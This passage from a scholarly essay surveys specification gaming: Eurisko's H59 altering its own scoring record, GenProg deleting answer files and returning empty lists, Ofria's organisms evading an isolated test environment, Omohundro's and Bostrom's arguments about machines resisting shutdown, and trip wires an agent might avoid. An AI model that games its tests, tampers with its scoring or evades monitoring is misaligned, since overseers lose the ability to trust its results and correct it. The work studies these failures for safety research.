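Sims's creatures and Layzell's radio raised their scores through behaviour that the designer was measuring. H59, a heuristic in Eurisko, instead changed the record that the program used to calculate the score. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm does not give its candidates access to that record. Lenat found this hard to prevent, because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code and could have changed any safeguard he added. He finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not modify it.

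Eurisko also found loopholes in Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of ships. The journalist George Johnson reports that it easily won the game's 1981 tournament. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat did not mind the loopholes because he wanted to win, but he noted that most such findings would be of little use to a real navy.

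### Omohundro and Yampolskiy on counterfeit rewards

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro retold the story of H59, which he called a "parasite" rule, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He expected a more advanced machine, able to examine itself, to treat such rules as a threat to its goal and guard against them. But he worried that a machine with a well-protected goal would also resist being switched off and take resources from people.

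Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a talk from March 2008, describes a chess robot whose goal is to increase a stored count of games won. The robot can simply change the count. Omohundro said that the problem disappears if the designer states the goal in terms of what should happen in the world. That would deal with H59, but it would not have helped Sims, whose score already measured what the creatures did in their simulated world. The creatures fell over because the score measured speed, which was a poor substitute for walking.

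Omohundro applied his argument to any sufficiently powerful system that pursues a goal, including one built from genetic algorithms. *AI prediction case study 5*, a later assessment of his claims, objects that they need further assumptions, because humans are intelligent and do not generally behave like his chess robot. A possible answer appears in his talk, where he said that competition removes only the weaknesses that rivals are currently exploiting, whereas a self-improving machine would look for all its possible weaknesses. This difference would explain why people are a poor guide to such machines, but it also makes Eurisko a poor guide, because Eurisko did not examine itself in this way.

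In 2014 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, published *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, a paper about "wireheading", in which a system triggers its own reward instead of doing the work that should earn it. He calls examples in machines "very rare" and gives two, both from Eurisko. One is H59. In the other, Eurisko came to rate making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and then did nothing for the rest of the night.

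Examples are rare if wireheading means tampering with the reward itself, because most evolved exploits left the scoring alone. Even so, someone looking for real cases in 2013 had found none later than Eurisko. Yampolskiy treats the two cases as proofs of concept. His warning about future systems also depends on his prediction that they will be superintelligent and able to modify themselves. He thinks Lenat's repair would probably work on systems below human level, but that a superintelligent system could break through the protection or get someone else to do so.

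In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), Yampolskiy and Spellchecker listed such cases in a timeline of AI failures, including a 1982 entry on discovery software that learned to cheat. They expected failures to become steadily more frequent and serious. A list of published failures is weak evidence for such a trend, because the number of AI systems and attention to them also grow.

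### Yudkowsky's examples

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), wrote about these dangers before the others. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) is a book-length plan for a benevolent machine. His announcement of it, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), lists directed evolution and wireheading among its subjects.

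Yudkowsky's clearest example of selection going wrong came from biology. In a 2007 blog post, he described a 1970s experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade bred flour beetles, choosing the groups with the fewest adults. The beetles evolved to eat more eggs and larvae. Some biologists had expected selection between groups to produce animals that held back from breeding. Yudkowsky's conclusion, which is also the general lesson of the evolved exploits, was that people tend to expect selection to find the solutions they would like, when it finds whatever works.

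Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 book chapter on AI risk relied on a story about the US Army. In the story, researchers trained a neural network to spot tanks in photographs of a forest, and it seemed to work. They then found that all the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and all those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Nobody has traced the story to an actual experiment, and it is probably a legend.

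Yudkowsky used the story against Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had proposed in 2001 that superintelligent machines should value expressions of human happiness. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard saw a draft in 2006 and objected. Yudkowsky replied in an email, *Two draft papers* (2006), that he had singled out Hibbard for putting the idea in print, though other researchers had made similar mistakes.

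Hibbard thought it unfair to judge his proposal by the failure of a simple algorithm he had never recommended. He argued that a superintelligent machine would recognize human expressions better than people do, so it would not mistake tiny pictures for them. This is the usual objection to arguing from toy systems to capable ones. Yudkowsky answered in another 2008 blog post that a machine can distinguish a picture from a person without its goals depending on the difference. Many rules fit the same training examples, and greater intelligence does not make a machine adopt the rule its designer intended.

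The answer is sound, because knowing what someone wants is different from wanting it too, but it shows only that the failure is possible. A legend about tanks does not show how often it happens. Thompson's and Layzell's papers would have been better evidence. Yudkowsky did discuss Eurisko in his 2008 debate with Hanson, but as an early self-improving program that stalled rather than as an example of an exploit.

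### Evolved circuits in *Superintelligence*

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought Thompson's circuit and the evolved radio to a much larger audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He discusses them in connection with "tool AI", a proposal to build software that answers requests and has no goals of its own. Bostrom objects that such software may still have to search for solutions, and that a powerful search may find one its user never intended. He cites the circuits as evidence that even simple evolutionary searches can meet a formal criterion in ways the user did not expect.

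Some of the circuits needed an oscilloscope only as a path to ground. Bostrom writes that they sensed whether someone was monitoring the board with one, which might suggest that they could tell when a person was watching. He also groups together the two main cases, Thompson's circuit and the radio, although only Thompson's circuit did its job.

The circuits show that a search with no intelligence can defeat its user's purpose, but not that the problem grows with intelligence or would be catastrophic in a more capable system. Bostrom argued for those claims with imagined cases, such as a machine that makes people smile by paralysing their faces. He anticipated the objection that a superintelligent machine would understand what its designers meant, and replied that it might well understand, but its goal would still be the one in its code.

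The same dispute arose on the website LessWrong over *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering*, a 2014 MIRI post. The post warns that a powerful search is likely to find solutions that would never occur to a human, so an early version's good behaviour may not predict how a later version will behave. A commenter objected that this assumed a superhuman intelligence from the start. The evolved radio is evidence against part of this objection, because a simple search found a solution that surprised the radio's designers, but it is not evidence of what happens as a system grows more capable.

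In a research agenda of the same year, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, both at MIRI, drew a narrower conclusion from the radio. They pointed out that the search would not have found this solution on a simulated circuit board with only the features that seemed relevant. A theory that neatly separates an agent from its surroundings will therefore miss some of the agent's options. This inference is much safer than Bostrom's because it depends on what the circuit board made possible, and the radio is direct evidence of that.

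### Amodei and colleagues on reward hacking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used evolved exploits in its case for ordinary machine learning research. Its section on "reward hacking", the paper's term for specification gaming, cites work by Thompson and by Bird and Layzell as evidence that the problem is real.

Amodei and his co-authors relied less on the case than Bostrom had. They wrote mainly about systems that engineers might soon build, such as a cleaning robot that disables its vision because it is rewarded for seeing no mess. They concluded from examples in several fields that reward hacking may be a deep and general problem and will probably become more common as agents and their environments grow more complex. The objection about toy systems is weaker here, because an evolved circuit is closer to a learning robot than to a superintelligence. Their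 prediction also fits Skalse and colleagues' later analysis, in which a larger set of options can make a previously harmless flaw exploitable.

Amodei and colleagues also proposed experiments and remedies, including a "trip wire", a weakness that designers leave in a system on purpose and monitor. In Eurisko, for example, Lenat could have left a false list of discoverers open to editing and set an alarm for any heuristic that changed it. They warned that a very capable agent might avoid the trap.

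### Criticism of machine ethics

Three publications from these years addressed machine ethics directly. The most detailed was *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, also at MIRI. They imagine a "Golem Genie" that has unlimited power, follows its instructions literally, and will enforce any moral theory throughout the universe. They use it as a model for a "machine superoptimizer", a machine extremely good at achieving whatever goal it has, and consider what would follow if it enforced each of several theories.

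| Goal or method | Result that Muehlhauser and Helm expect |
|---|---|
| Maximize pleasure | The machine fills its surroundings with tiny digital minds that repeat one pleasant experience |
| Minimize human suffering | It kills everyone painlessly |
| Satisfy human desires | It alters people's brains so that they want only something easy to provide, such as lying on the ground |
| Obey fixed rules | It finds a way round the rules or deletes them |
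| Learn principles from cases | It learns the wrong principle from coincidences in the cases |

The last row is a criticism of work such as Guarini's neural network for moral judgments. As evidence, Muehlhauser and Helm quote the tank story, their only example of a learning system that went wrong. They do not discuss evolving moral agents or cite an evolved exploit. Yet Sims, Thompson and Layzell had documented overly literal solutions in systems with no special power, so published work supported the literalness half of the Golem Genie comparison better than the tank story did.

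Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox's *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), printed in the philosophy journal *Topoi* in 2013, was harsher. They complain that most papers in machine ethics argue about which human ethical theory to put into machines, and that the field has made no real progress. They say that a machine smarter than people could get round any rule, and that passing a moral Turing test would show that a machine can predict moral judgments, not that it will act on them. They want a new field of safety engineering, in which researchers give machines safe goals and, ideally, prove that the machines will keep them.

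Yampolskiy and Fox's paper cites no evolved exploit and does not mention Eurisko, although Yampolskiy used it soon afterwards. They warn that nobody can fully isolate a computer, because even the tiny currents inside it affect the outside world, and a superintelligence might find a use for them. They support this with a 2005 post to an internet mailing list and an earlier paper of Yampolskiy's. They could have cited Bird and Layzell's paper on the evolved radio, which was ten years old by then.

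Their references do contain two links between the fields. They count Diana Gordon's research on adaptive agents, which included checks on evolving plans, among the early work in safety engineering, the field they were proposing. They also cite *EthicALife*, which Wallach and Allen, two founders of machine ethics, presented in June 2006 at a workshop of the tenth Artificial Life conference. Ray had published his account of Tierra in the same research community.

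Miles Brundage's *Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2014) was more moderate. Brundage accepted that machine ethics could make good behaviour more likely in some situations, but argued that it could not guarantee such behaviour. His main reasons were the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world, none of which depends on an evolved exploit. He added that even a technical solution would not be enough to secure good results for society. The article appeared immediately before Yampolskiy's article on Eurisko in a journal issue on the risks of general AI, which the philosopher Vincent Müller introduced.

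Direct replies from machine ethicists are hard to find. The linguist András Kornai defended machine morality by arguing that even a very powerful machine has provable limits, such as being unable to square the circle with ruler and compass. He hoped to restrain machines in a similar way with an argument from the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who held that any agent acting for a purpose contradicts itself if it denies other agents their basic rights. If the argument is valid, it might constrain a machine that reasons about its actions and avoids contradictions, but it would not constrain an evolved circuit, which does neither.

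*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, rejected Omohundro's claim that a goal-seeking system will treat its goal as justifying any means.

Yampolskiy and Fox observed that machine ethics dealt with machines of roughly human intelligence or below, so machine ethicists could also reasonably say that arguments about superintelligence did not concern them. The evolved exploits would have been harder to dismiss, because they came from systems far simpler than the moral agents that machine ethicists hoped to build.

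## The 2018 collection of anecdotes and what it can show

Before 2018, anyone who wanted many examples of evolved exploits had to gather them from scattered papers or hear them at conferences. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic, three researchers in digital evolution, then organized a paper that collected such examples, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They posted the first version online in March 2018, and the journal *Artificial Life* published a longer one in 2020.

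### How the organizers made the collection

The organizers asked for anecdotes on digital evolution mailing lists and chose from 90 submissions. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so the people who ran the experiments put their names to the accounts. The journal version by Lehman and colleagues presents 32 anecdotes in four categories, drawn from the work of more than 50 researchers. The first two categories, misspecified fitness functions and unintended debugging, concern gaming. The third covers valid solutions that were better or stranger than expected, and the fourth covers results that resemble something in nature.

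The two gaming categories take up 11 of the article's 27 headed entries, five on misspecified fitness functions and six on unintended debugging. Some entries combine several stories, so the 11 entries cover 18 experiments, 10 in the first category and 8 in the second.

The division between software bugs and misspecified fitness functions is loose. An earlier version of the article, with 27 anecdotes, listed three stories about lenses, carbon atoms and rock layers as software bugs, and the journal version moved them to misspecified fitness functions. Either choice is defensible. In the carbon experiment, for example, the physics model let atoms overlap, which is a simulator fault, but the same model also supplied the fitness score. The split of 10 to 8 therefore doesn't show which kind of failure is more common.

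### Krcah's jumping creatures

Peter Krcah, at Charles University in Prague, bred virtual creatures to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature on the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground. It also occasionally produced tall towers that scored well without moving, because their centre of gravity was already high.

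Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times better. When he watched them, he saw that they were falling rather than jumping. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

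A rough calculation shows why each rule failed. We assume that the jumper and the tower each have their centre of gravity halfway up, and that the pole is 70 centimetres long.

| Creature | First score (height of centre) | Second score (rise of lowest block) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm jumper that rises 7 cm | 14.5 cm | 7 cm |
| 30 cm tower that stands still | 15 cm | 0 cm |
| 70 cm pole that flips upside down | at least 35 cm | up to 70 cm |

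Under the second rule, a motionless tower scored nothing, but a tall creature could still score well by turning over. Krcah might have done better to score the lowest point of the whole body at each moment, since a flipping pole has its head near the ground when its foot is high. The collection does not report a third rule.

### GenProg and its tests

GenProg repairs faulty programs. A user supplies the code and a set of tests, and GenProg evolves changes to the code, scoring each version by the number of tests it passes. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, value it mainly for showing that a computer can produce useful patches for non-trivial bugs. The collection describes three cases in which GenProg produced something other than a useful patch.

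MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the output was in order. A list a₁, a₂, …, aₙ passes such a test if

aᵢ ≤ aᵢ₊₁ for every i from 1 to n − 1.

GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. An empty list has no neighbouring numbers to compare, so it can't be out of order. Also testing whether the output contained the same numbers as the input would have ruled out the empty list. Gordon's proof about agents' plans had the same weakness, because a plan that allows no actions can't break any rules.

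In another project, researchers scored programs on how closely their output matched the correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs that were clearly still broken suddenly got perfect scores. One candidate had deleted the answer files when it ran, and because the scoring code gave full marks when it found no file, every other candidate got a perfect score too. Like Eurisko's heuristic H59, this candidate interfered with the records used for scoring, and Lenat's remedy would have worked here as well.

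The third project limited each candidate program's processor time to stop it from running endlessly. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time and so never reached the limit. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them.

Lehman and colleagues report that in all three cases researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain actions. They cite Weimer (2013), *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, for the empty list and the sleeping programs. This was a keynote talk whose outline includes a part on mistakes. They cite a 2010 paper by Schulte, Forrest and Weimer for the deleted files. Howard and Muntean proposed evolving moral agents in 2014, so they could probably have found all three cases in print, though in conference proceedings on software engineering.

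### Ofria's organisms and the test environment

Charles Ofria, at Michigan State University, studied how digital organisms cope with frequent mutations. The organisms were self-copying programs that could run faster, and so copy faster, by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to separate this advantage from robustness against harmful mutations, so he tried to remove every mutation that sped up copying. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

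Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared, so they passed the test while copying quickly everywhere else.

He then gave the test environment the same random mixture of inputs as the main one. This helped, but rates still rose, because organisms evolved that performed the tasks only some of the time. Suppose that a mutant performs a task with probability q on each occasion, and that it faces one occasion in the test and one afterwards. It passes if it does not perform the task in the test, and it gains speed if it performs the task later. The chance of both is

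(1 − q) × q,

which is largest when q = 1/2. Half of such mutants pass, and half of those then gain the advantage. An organism that always performed the task would never pass, while one that never performed it would gain nothing. The test took place only when a mutation occurred, so exact copies of a successful mutant did not have to pass it again.

Ofria finally tracked copying rates along each line of descent and removed, as the experiment ran, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This worked because he was now measuring what the organisms did in the main environment.

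The organisms had no fitness function, but Ofria's test was a stated criterion, and they met it in a way that defeated its purpose. The case is a warning to anyone who hopes to make evolved agents safe by testing them separately. Ofria tested mutants in isolation from the population, but the results decided which ones survived, so selection favoured mutants that passed. The same would happen if designers used a moral Turing test as a filter.

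### Exploits in simulators and games

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small simulated cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots evolved with only a few cells, and in one long step their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed those cells back up, which gave the robots free energy and made them vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

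As a hypothetical example, a cell moving down at 1 metre per second sinks 1 millimetre into the ground in a time step of a thousandth of a second, but 1 centimetre in a step ten times as long. If the ground pushes back like a spring, the energy it returns grows with the square of the depth, so the longer step gives the robot 100 times as much. The simulator used by Cheney's team based the time step on the robot's body, so the body affected how accurately the robot was simulated. The team increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum size of a robot, and adjusted the calculation of the time step.

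A similar weakness decided a 1997 tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board, held at the end of Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin. One entry, an evolved neural network, could choose very distant squares because its outputs grew exponentially. It won many games by making such a move right away. The other programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

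With an exponential output, an input of only 14 produces a coordinate of about 1.2 million. A stored board one million squares on each side has 10¹² squares and takes up a terabyte of memory at one byte per square. Whether this was gaming depends on whose purpose we judge it by. The network's author may have wanted only to win, as Lenat did with his Traveller fleets, but a teacher would presumably have wanted the programs to play the game.

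The most recent case in the collection involves the Atari game Q*bert. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved a program to get the highest score it could, and the program exploited two bugs. In the first, which players already knew about, it lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it. The game awarded points for the enemy but did not deduct a life, so the program could repeat the trick until the run reached its limit of 100,000 frames. The second bug was new, and even after decades of play, developers of the original game did not know of it, though they had worked on a different version. If the program finished the first level in a particular way, the game did not move on to the second. The platforms blinked, and points kept accumulating while the program moved about with no apparent aim. The program scored nearly a million points, compared with a previous best of about 24,000.

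### The remaining cases

Sims's creatures and Feldt's aircraft brakes account for three more of the 18 experiments. The others are these:

- Neural networks that were supposed to learn which foods were poisonous ignored the food. Food and poison always alternated, so the networks simply reversed their last result. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune fixed this by randomizing the order.
- Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that performed twice as well as designs which earlier work had identified as probably the best possible. One of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.
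- William Punch searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an energy model that physicists had supplied. The search put all the atoms at the same point.
- Marc Schoenauer and colleagues inferred underground rock layers from echoes. The best-scoring layouts were chaotic piles that an expert rejected at once.
- Robots in the video game NERO evolved a wiggle that carried them up walls that players had built as obstacles. The developers closed the loophole.
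- Researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper. The search found a way to strike a box so that the impact forced the gripper open and it held the box.
- In 1996 Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved controllers for a simulated arm whose main motor was off because of a bug. The controllers swung the elbow hard enough to turn the whole robot.

The 16 entries in the other two categories are mostly about successes. Organisms evolved a step counter to detect where a trail of food ended. A six-legged robot that had to walk without its feet touching the ground turned over and walked on its elbows. Some robots signalled food at a poison source, and others hid their signal light behind the food. Wheeled robots reached a lamp by spinning. A picture of an alien face evolved into a picture of a car, which gave Kenneth Stanley the idea for a search method with no objective. Other researchers evolved furniture,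 dance music and prize-winning art. The entries also include Thompson's circuit and a logic program that looked too short to work. The program's makers suspected an exploit, but they tested every possible case and found that it was correct.

The biological category includes Ray's parasites, soft robots that moved like inchworms, a useless fin that mutation could shrink but not remove, and organisms that doubled their genomes through a flaw in their copying loop. Some organisms evolved a complex function through harmful mutations. One model unexpectedly reproduced a known relation between mutation rate and genome size, and in another experiment genes that reduced fitness survived because they overlapped with essential ones.

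One of these biological entries is relevant to gaming, although nothing in it raises a score. Evolved programs tend to fill up with junk code. Suppose a program has 20 instructions, all of them working, and each mutation changes one instruction at random. Every mutation hits working code, but if the program also has 180 junk instructions, only one mutation in ten does. The junk doesn't improve the program's score, but more of its offspring keep that score, so junk spreads and slows the search. In a related experiment, researchers let organisms' mutation rates evolve, and the rates fell to zero, which stopped further improvement.

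A reader of *The many ways AIs behave badly*, a LessWrong post about the collection, suggested a further case. Some animals carry "driving genes", which reach more than half of an animal's offspring by interfering with how genes are passed on. An artificial genome could contain something similar if the algorithm combines parents' genomes. Evolution can therefore produce results the designer didn't want even when the score and the simulator are both correct, because the copying process can favour some genomes for reasons unrelated to their score.

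### How researchers ended the exploits

In several of the accounts, the search exploits the score the researcher wrote, and the researcher repairs it. Sometimes the search then exploits the repaired version.

| Case | First exploit | Repair | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krcah's jumpers | Motionless towers | Score the rise of the lowest block | Flipping poles; no further repair reported |
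| Ofria's organisms | No copying when the fixed test inputs appeared | Random test inputs | Tasks performed at random, until Ofria tracked whole lineages |
| Punch's carbon atoms | All atoms at one point | A corrected energy model | Another physical law broken; the physicists withdrew |
| GenProg | Empty lists, deleted answers, sleeping programs | New scores or forbidden actions | Working repairs, eventually |
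| Cheney's soft robots | Free energy from sinking into the ground | Three changes to the simulator | More realistic movement |
| Ellefsen's networks | Alternating answers | Random order of items | Problem solved |
| Tic-tac-toe network | Distant moves that crashed opponents | None reported | Opponents forfeited |
| Q*bert player | Endless points from two bugs | None reported | The frame limit ended each run |

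The collection reports a repair in 11 of the 18 experiments and a second exploit in three of them (Krcah's, Ofria's and Punch's). The physicists working with Punch asked, "Why did your genetic algorithm violate the laws of physics?" His team asked in turn why the physics model had not caught the problem. The physicists ended the collaboration after the second failure.

A repair is likely to work if it removes the whole regularity that the search relied on. Randomising the order did this for Ellefsen's networks because it left no fixed pattern to learn. Krcah's repair was narrower. He wrote it to rule out towers, but the search then ran again over every body that the new rule allowed. Ofria's second repair succeeded where his first had failed because he stopped relying on a sample of behaviour. He could do this because he cared about copying speed, which was easy to measure directly, whereas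 a designer who cares about honesty or fairness has no such measurement.

### How much the stories prove

The organizers asked for surprising stories and kept the best ones, so the collection has no denominator. Nobody knows how many evolutionary experiments researchers ran in those decades or how many went as planned. Suppose that they ran N experiments, that a fraction g of them involved gaming, and that each gamed experiment had a chance r of reaching the collection. The expected number of cases is

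N × g × r.

If there were 10,000 experiments, the 18 cases could mean that 1% of them involved gaming and 18% of those reached the collection. They could equally mean that 36% involved gaming and 0.5% of those reached it. The collection doesn't contain the data needed to tell these possibilities apart.

Selecting anecdotes for surprise makes gaming look more common than it is, but gaming that goes unnoticed makes it look rarer. Krcah learned what his flipping poles were doing only because he watched them. A researcher might never have suspected an exploit that raised scores by 5% instead of tenfold, and would have published it as a success. Lehman and colleagues infer from the number and variety of the stories that surprise is common in digital evolution. The stories alone do not establish this, though it may be true. Lehman and colleagues themselves propose a survey of how often practitioners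 are surprised.

Better measurements exist for program repair. When researchers ran GenProg and three other repair tools on a standard set of faulty programs and checked the patches against formal specifications, the tools were generally more likely to accept a spurious fix than to produce a real one. Many of the spurious fixes may be dull mistakes rather than ingenious tricks, and the result applies only to those programs and tests. Still, it suggests that, at least in this field, passing the tests without fixing the program is not rare.

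Another weakness is that some of the stories rest mainly on memory. Earlier papers describe others, including the GenProg cases, the strange rock layers and the Q*bert bugs. But the article cites no earlier publication for Punch's carbon atoms, and only a personal communication for the robots that hid their lights. The article calls the collection fact-checked, but in many cases the only people who could check a story were those who told it. Retelling also embellishes stories. The earlier version joked that the physicists may have left because they wanted a problem solver rather than an "edge case detector", and it described Ofria as winning a fight against clever organisms. The journal version drops both remarks.

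These weaknesses matter much less for the claim that gaming happens at all. A single true case would establish that, and several cases remain even if every undocumented story is discarded. The cases also come from many kinds of system, including physics simulators, software tests, board games and chemistry, and from groups with no code in common, so they are hard to attribute to one careless laboratory or one bad program. For machine ethics, the collection supports a warning that an evolved moral agent might score well in an unacceptable way. It gives no probability of this, and it does not show that the method is hopeless, since in most of the cases with a reported repair the researchers eventually got what they wanted.

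### Why the stories had stayed out of print

Lehman and colleagues give three reasons why researchers seldom published such results:

1. Surprise is a subjective experience, and many scientists think that it has no place in a scientific article.
2. The surprising behaviour usually had nothing to do with the research question, or got in its way.
3. Articles conventionally report the final, successful experiments as if they were the only ones. Reviewers often punish authors who depart from this.

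The third reason fits Feldt, whose 1998 article on aircraft brakes left out the overflow that he later described in the collection. But the collection overstates its case in calling the phenomenon common knowledge among experienced researchers yet "nowhere to be found in the academic literature". Sims had warned in 1994 that evolving creatures would exploit any bug. The rock-layer story comes from a 1999 paper by Mansanne, Carrere, Ehinger and Schoenauer, *Evolutionary algorithms as fitness function debuggers*, whose title comes close to stating the general lesson. Elsewhere the collection says, more accurately, that some unexpected results had appeared in print and most had not.

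### The collection and AI safety

In their closing discussion, Lehman and colleagues link the misspecified fitness functions to AI safety, citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Amodei and colleagues' paper on reward hacking. They offer their list as concrete evidence of how hard it is to predict what behaviour an incentive will produce. They add that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about this but still get comical results from new simulations. They therefore suggest digital evolution as a training ground for people who want to design safer reward functions. The discussion does not mention machine ethics.

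They advise researchers to distrust their own fitness functions, to look for ways an agent could exploit each design decision, and to watch evolved solutions instead of relying on their scores. They consider this most important where safety is at stake, and call for careful supervision when engineers apply evolution to real systems. The article quotes a similar maxim, "you get what you select for", from chemists who breed proteins in the laboratory.

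Early readers took the collection in different ways. Improbable Research's *Artificial Life Breeds Surprising Duh Moments for Its Programmers* (2018) presented it as comedy. *The many ways AIs behave badly* stressed that the examples came from existing programs, not from theoretical arguments about a future superintelligence. The collection gave writers on AI risk many more real cases to cite.

In April 2018 the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna published a broader list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which combined the cases from Lehman and colleagues with lists by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others. She left out solutions that were merely surprising. The list began with 30 examples, and readers submitted about 20 more within two years. Krakovna found it useful in argument because people who hear of one exploit tend to reply that the designer could just close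 the loophole, which is less convincing after 50 examples. The list has the same limits as evidence of how often specification gaming happens, since contributors send in only failures.

Krakovna's post does not give the share of its examples that came from evolutionary systems. Any count would depend on the date, because the list keeps changing, and on how one classifies mixed cases. The Q*bert player, for instance, came from an evolutionary algorithm but exploited a game that researchers mainly use to test reinforcement learning. Writers on LessWrong were still linking to the post in July 2026.

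## Evolved robots and evolved code since 2019

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) cites the 2018 collection as evidence that a search can optimize a sensible-looking fitness function in undesirable ways. Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman were two of the collection's organizers. The paper also cites Danielson's book and the 2005 article by Allen, Smit and Wallach for the idea that moral behaviour might emerge in artificial life. Few later papers have connected specification gaming and machine ethics so directly. Meanwhile, researchers have begun to use language models to evolve programs, and specification gaming occurs in these searches too.

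### Safety in open-ended search

An open-ended search keeps producing new things instead of aiming at one target, as Tierra did. Ecoffet and colleagues separate three levels at which such a search can go wrong:

- The ideal objective is what the experimenter really wants, including that nobody gets hurt.
- The explicit incentives are the pressures the algorithm actually applies, such as survival and reproduction.
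- The agent incentives are what the evolved agents themselves pursue. Hunger, for example, kept our ancestors alive, but in rich countries it now contributes to more deaths from obesity than there are from starvation.

Specification gaming comes from a gap between the ideal objective and the explicit incentives. In an ordinary search, the designer can try to narrow this gap by refining the scoring function. An open-ended search has the gap by design, because its explicit incentive is only a guess about which conditions will lead to something interesting.

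Ecoffet and colleagues also question whether agents should stay faithful to the incentives that produced them. People use birth control, make art and care about justice, none of which evolution selected for directly, and much of what we value depends on this freedom. But people judge these departures by human standards, and an evolved agent could depart from its incentives in ways its designers would hate. Ecoffet and colleagues partly recognize this when they ask how likely evolution was to produce values like ours. They add that the prospects are better if moral truths exist independently of opinion, because capable agents might then reason their way to the same ones.

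The paper proposes experiments but runs none. In one, researchers would pause a search, copy it, and continue each copy with different random numbers to see how far the results diverge. In another, they would evolve agents in a crude simulator and then test them in a more accurate one, which would stand in for the real world. The second experiment would probably have exposed the soft robots that gained energy from long time steps, but it would not have exposed Sims's falling creatures, because a tall pole falls over in any good simulator.

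*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) also discusses the tension between creativity and control. It warns that constraints that work early in a search may fail as the system changes, so designers would have to keep updating them.

### Moral theories that vote tactically

Lehman also contributed to machine ethics. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) consider an agent that does not know which moral theory is right. The agent gives each theory a credence, the probability that the theory is correct, and chooses what to do by a vote among the theories.

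In one of their simulated dilemmas, a runaway trolley is heading for a group of people. The agent can do nothing, redirect the trolley towards two other people, or stop it by pushing a large man onto the track. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed. Deontology, which judges actions by rules, counts only the harm that the agent causes, and treats pushing as the worst option. With five people in the trolley's path, the values are:

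| | Push the man | Redirect the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Under the first voting method, each theory was represented by a voter with a limited supply of votes. Through trial and error, the voters learned to vote tactically, each putting all its votes on the option its theory ranked highest. The theory with the higher credence therefore always won, even by 51% to 49%. The agent essentially never redirected the trolley, although both theories rank that option second and it avoids the worst outcome for each.

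Ecoffet and Lehman's alternative does not let the theories choose their votes. It calculates the votes from their preferences, so that the total for each option is the sum over all theories of

C × (Q − μ) / σ,

where C is the theory's credence, Q is the value it gives the option, μ is its average value across the options, and σ is the standard deviation of those values. In this example σ is about 1.7 for both theories. Before weighting by credence, redirecting gets 0.39 from each. Pushing gets 0.98 from utilitarianism and −1.37 from deontology, and doing nothing gets the reverse. Redirecting therefore wins whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between 25% and 75%.

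This is a clear case of machine ethicists changing a design because its trained parts had exploited a rule. The new rule has a different weakness, because adding a "doomsday" option that both theories reject can increase one theory's σ more than the other's and so change which of the other options wins. Whoever writes the list of options could use this to influence the result. Ecoffet and Lehman also wondered whether theories under the first method might learn to create crises that force other theories to use up their votes, but they did not test this. They cite Amodei and colleagues on AI safety, but not the collection that Lehman had led.

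### Evolved robots and artificial organisms

Ágoston Eiben, a computer scientist who has written widely on evolutionary algorithms, wrote about the ethics of evolution with an ecologist and two philosophers. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) discuss physical robots that would reproduce through 3D printing and automated assembly. They call this second-order engineering because people build a system that builds the robots.

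One risk the article describes is "maladaptation". Robots that evolve for a task might dismantle houses for the stones or cut up car tyres for the rubber, because selection favours whatever works, regardless of other consequences. These examples illustrate the general lesson of the exploits, but they are imaginary, and the article cites no documented exploit.

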